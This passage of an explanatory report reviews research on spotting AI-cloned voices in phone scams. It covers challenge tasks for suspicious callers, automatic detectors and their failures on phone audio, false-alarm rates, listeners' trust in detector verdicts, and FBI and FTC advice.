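A live voice changer works best on ordinary speech. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) proposed asking a suspicious caller to do a task that the software would handle badly. In *PITCH* (2024), Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues tested 20 such tasks, including whispering, speaking in a high voice and talking with a hand cupped over the mouth. They recorded 100 people doing the tasks and used voice conversion software to turn each recording into the other participants' voices.

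On clips chosen to be difficult, listeners were right 52% of the time when the speaker talked normally, which is close to guessing. Their accuracy averaged 73% across the ten most useful tasks. It was 85% when the speaker cupped their mouth and 90% when they spoke while music with lyrics played, but only 59% when they spoke with a still mouth. Each task took the caller about six seconds.

These listeners did not know the speakers. Relatives might do better, or they might blame the odd sounds on the task. The method also becomes outdated quickly, since six of nine tasks that had worked against an older voice changer failed against the one Mittal and colleagues used. They did not test commercial cloning services. If a criminal plays a recording of a sobbing daughter and then speaks as her kidnapper, there is nobody to perform the task.

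### Software that listens to the call

Automatic detectors can do much better than people if they are trained on real phone calls. In *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025) tested detectors for Microsoft on staged calls in which 80 people played genuine and fraudulent customers of a call centre. When set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine speech, the best detectors caught 88% to 89% of AI voices fed directly into the phone line. The best result for voices played through a loudspeaker was 76%. Detectors trained only on laboratory data did far worse.

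Other tests show how fragile a high score can be:

- Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, found that the equal error rate of a simple detector rose from 9.5% to 23.5% when phone-style compression altered the audio.
- Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *SENTRY*, reached 94.75% accuracy on simulated landline audio, but their detector had trained on every voice generator in the test. A scammer can use a newer one.
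- Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues (2025), in *AUDDT*, found that a widely used detector labelled 82% of genuine recordings as fake after noise-removal software had cleaned them up. Calling apps often clean up speech in this way, so a real daughter could set off the alarm.

No independent results are available yet for commercial detectors on phone audio. According to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a detector company's own report, a public leaderboard had released telephone versions of its test clips by November 2026 but had published no scores for them. The detectors available to families may also be weaker. In a 2024 test of 84 clips described in NPR's *Using AI to detect AI-generated deepfakes can work for audio*, a detector sold only to businesses made three mistakes, while one open to the public got about half the clips wrong.

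Even the Microsoft detectors would mostly raise false alarms if they monitored every call. If one call in 1,000 were fake, and the software caught 88% of fakes and wrongly flagged 1% of genuine calls, only about 8% of its warnings would be correct. If it checked only urgent requests for money, using the earlier figure of 500 genuine ones, about 95% of its warnings would be correct.

People also have to believe the warning. Mittal and colleagues had 91 people judge clips, showed them the software's verdict and let them change their minds. The participants knew that the software was right 87.7% of the time. They corrected 45% of their mistakes when the software was right, but also abandoned 30% of their correct answers when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 73% to 79%, well below what they would have scored by always accepting the verdict. Giving a reason for the verdict made no significant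 difference. A parent who has just recognised a child's voice would probably be harder to persuade than these listeners, who had no stake in the answer.

### Advice that still relies on the ear

Some official advice relies on judgments that experiments show people make badly. In both notices, the FBI tells the public to listen closely to a caller's tone and choice of words, although it adds in the 2025 notice that cloned and real voices can sound nearly identical. Word choice may be worth attention when the caller claims to be a close friend, since friends noticed phrases that an AI imitation misused. Both notices also list visual flaws such as distorted hands and unrealistic eyes, but a similar list did not help the people Holmes and colleagues tested.

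In 2023 the FTC told people "Don't trust the voice", which fits the listening experiments much better. The FBI's suggestion to limit recordings and images online is untested as a defence for families. It may do little for anyone with a voicemail greeting, because some cloning software needs only a few seconds of speech.
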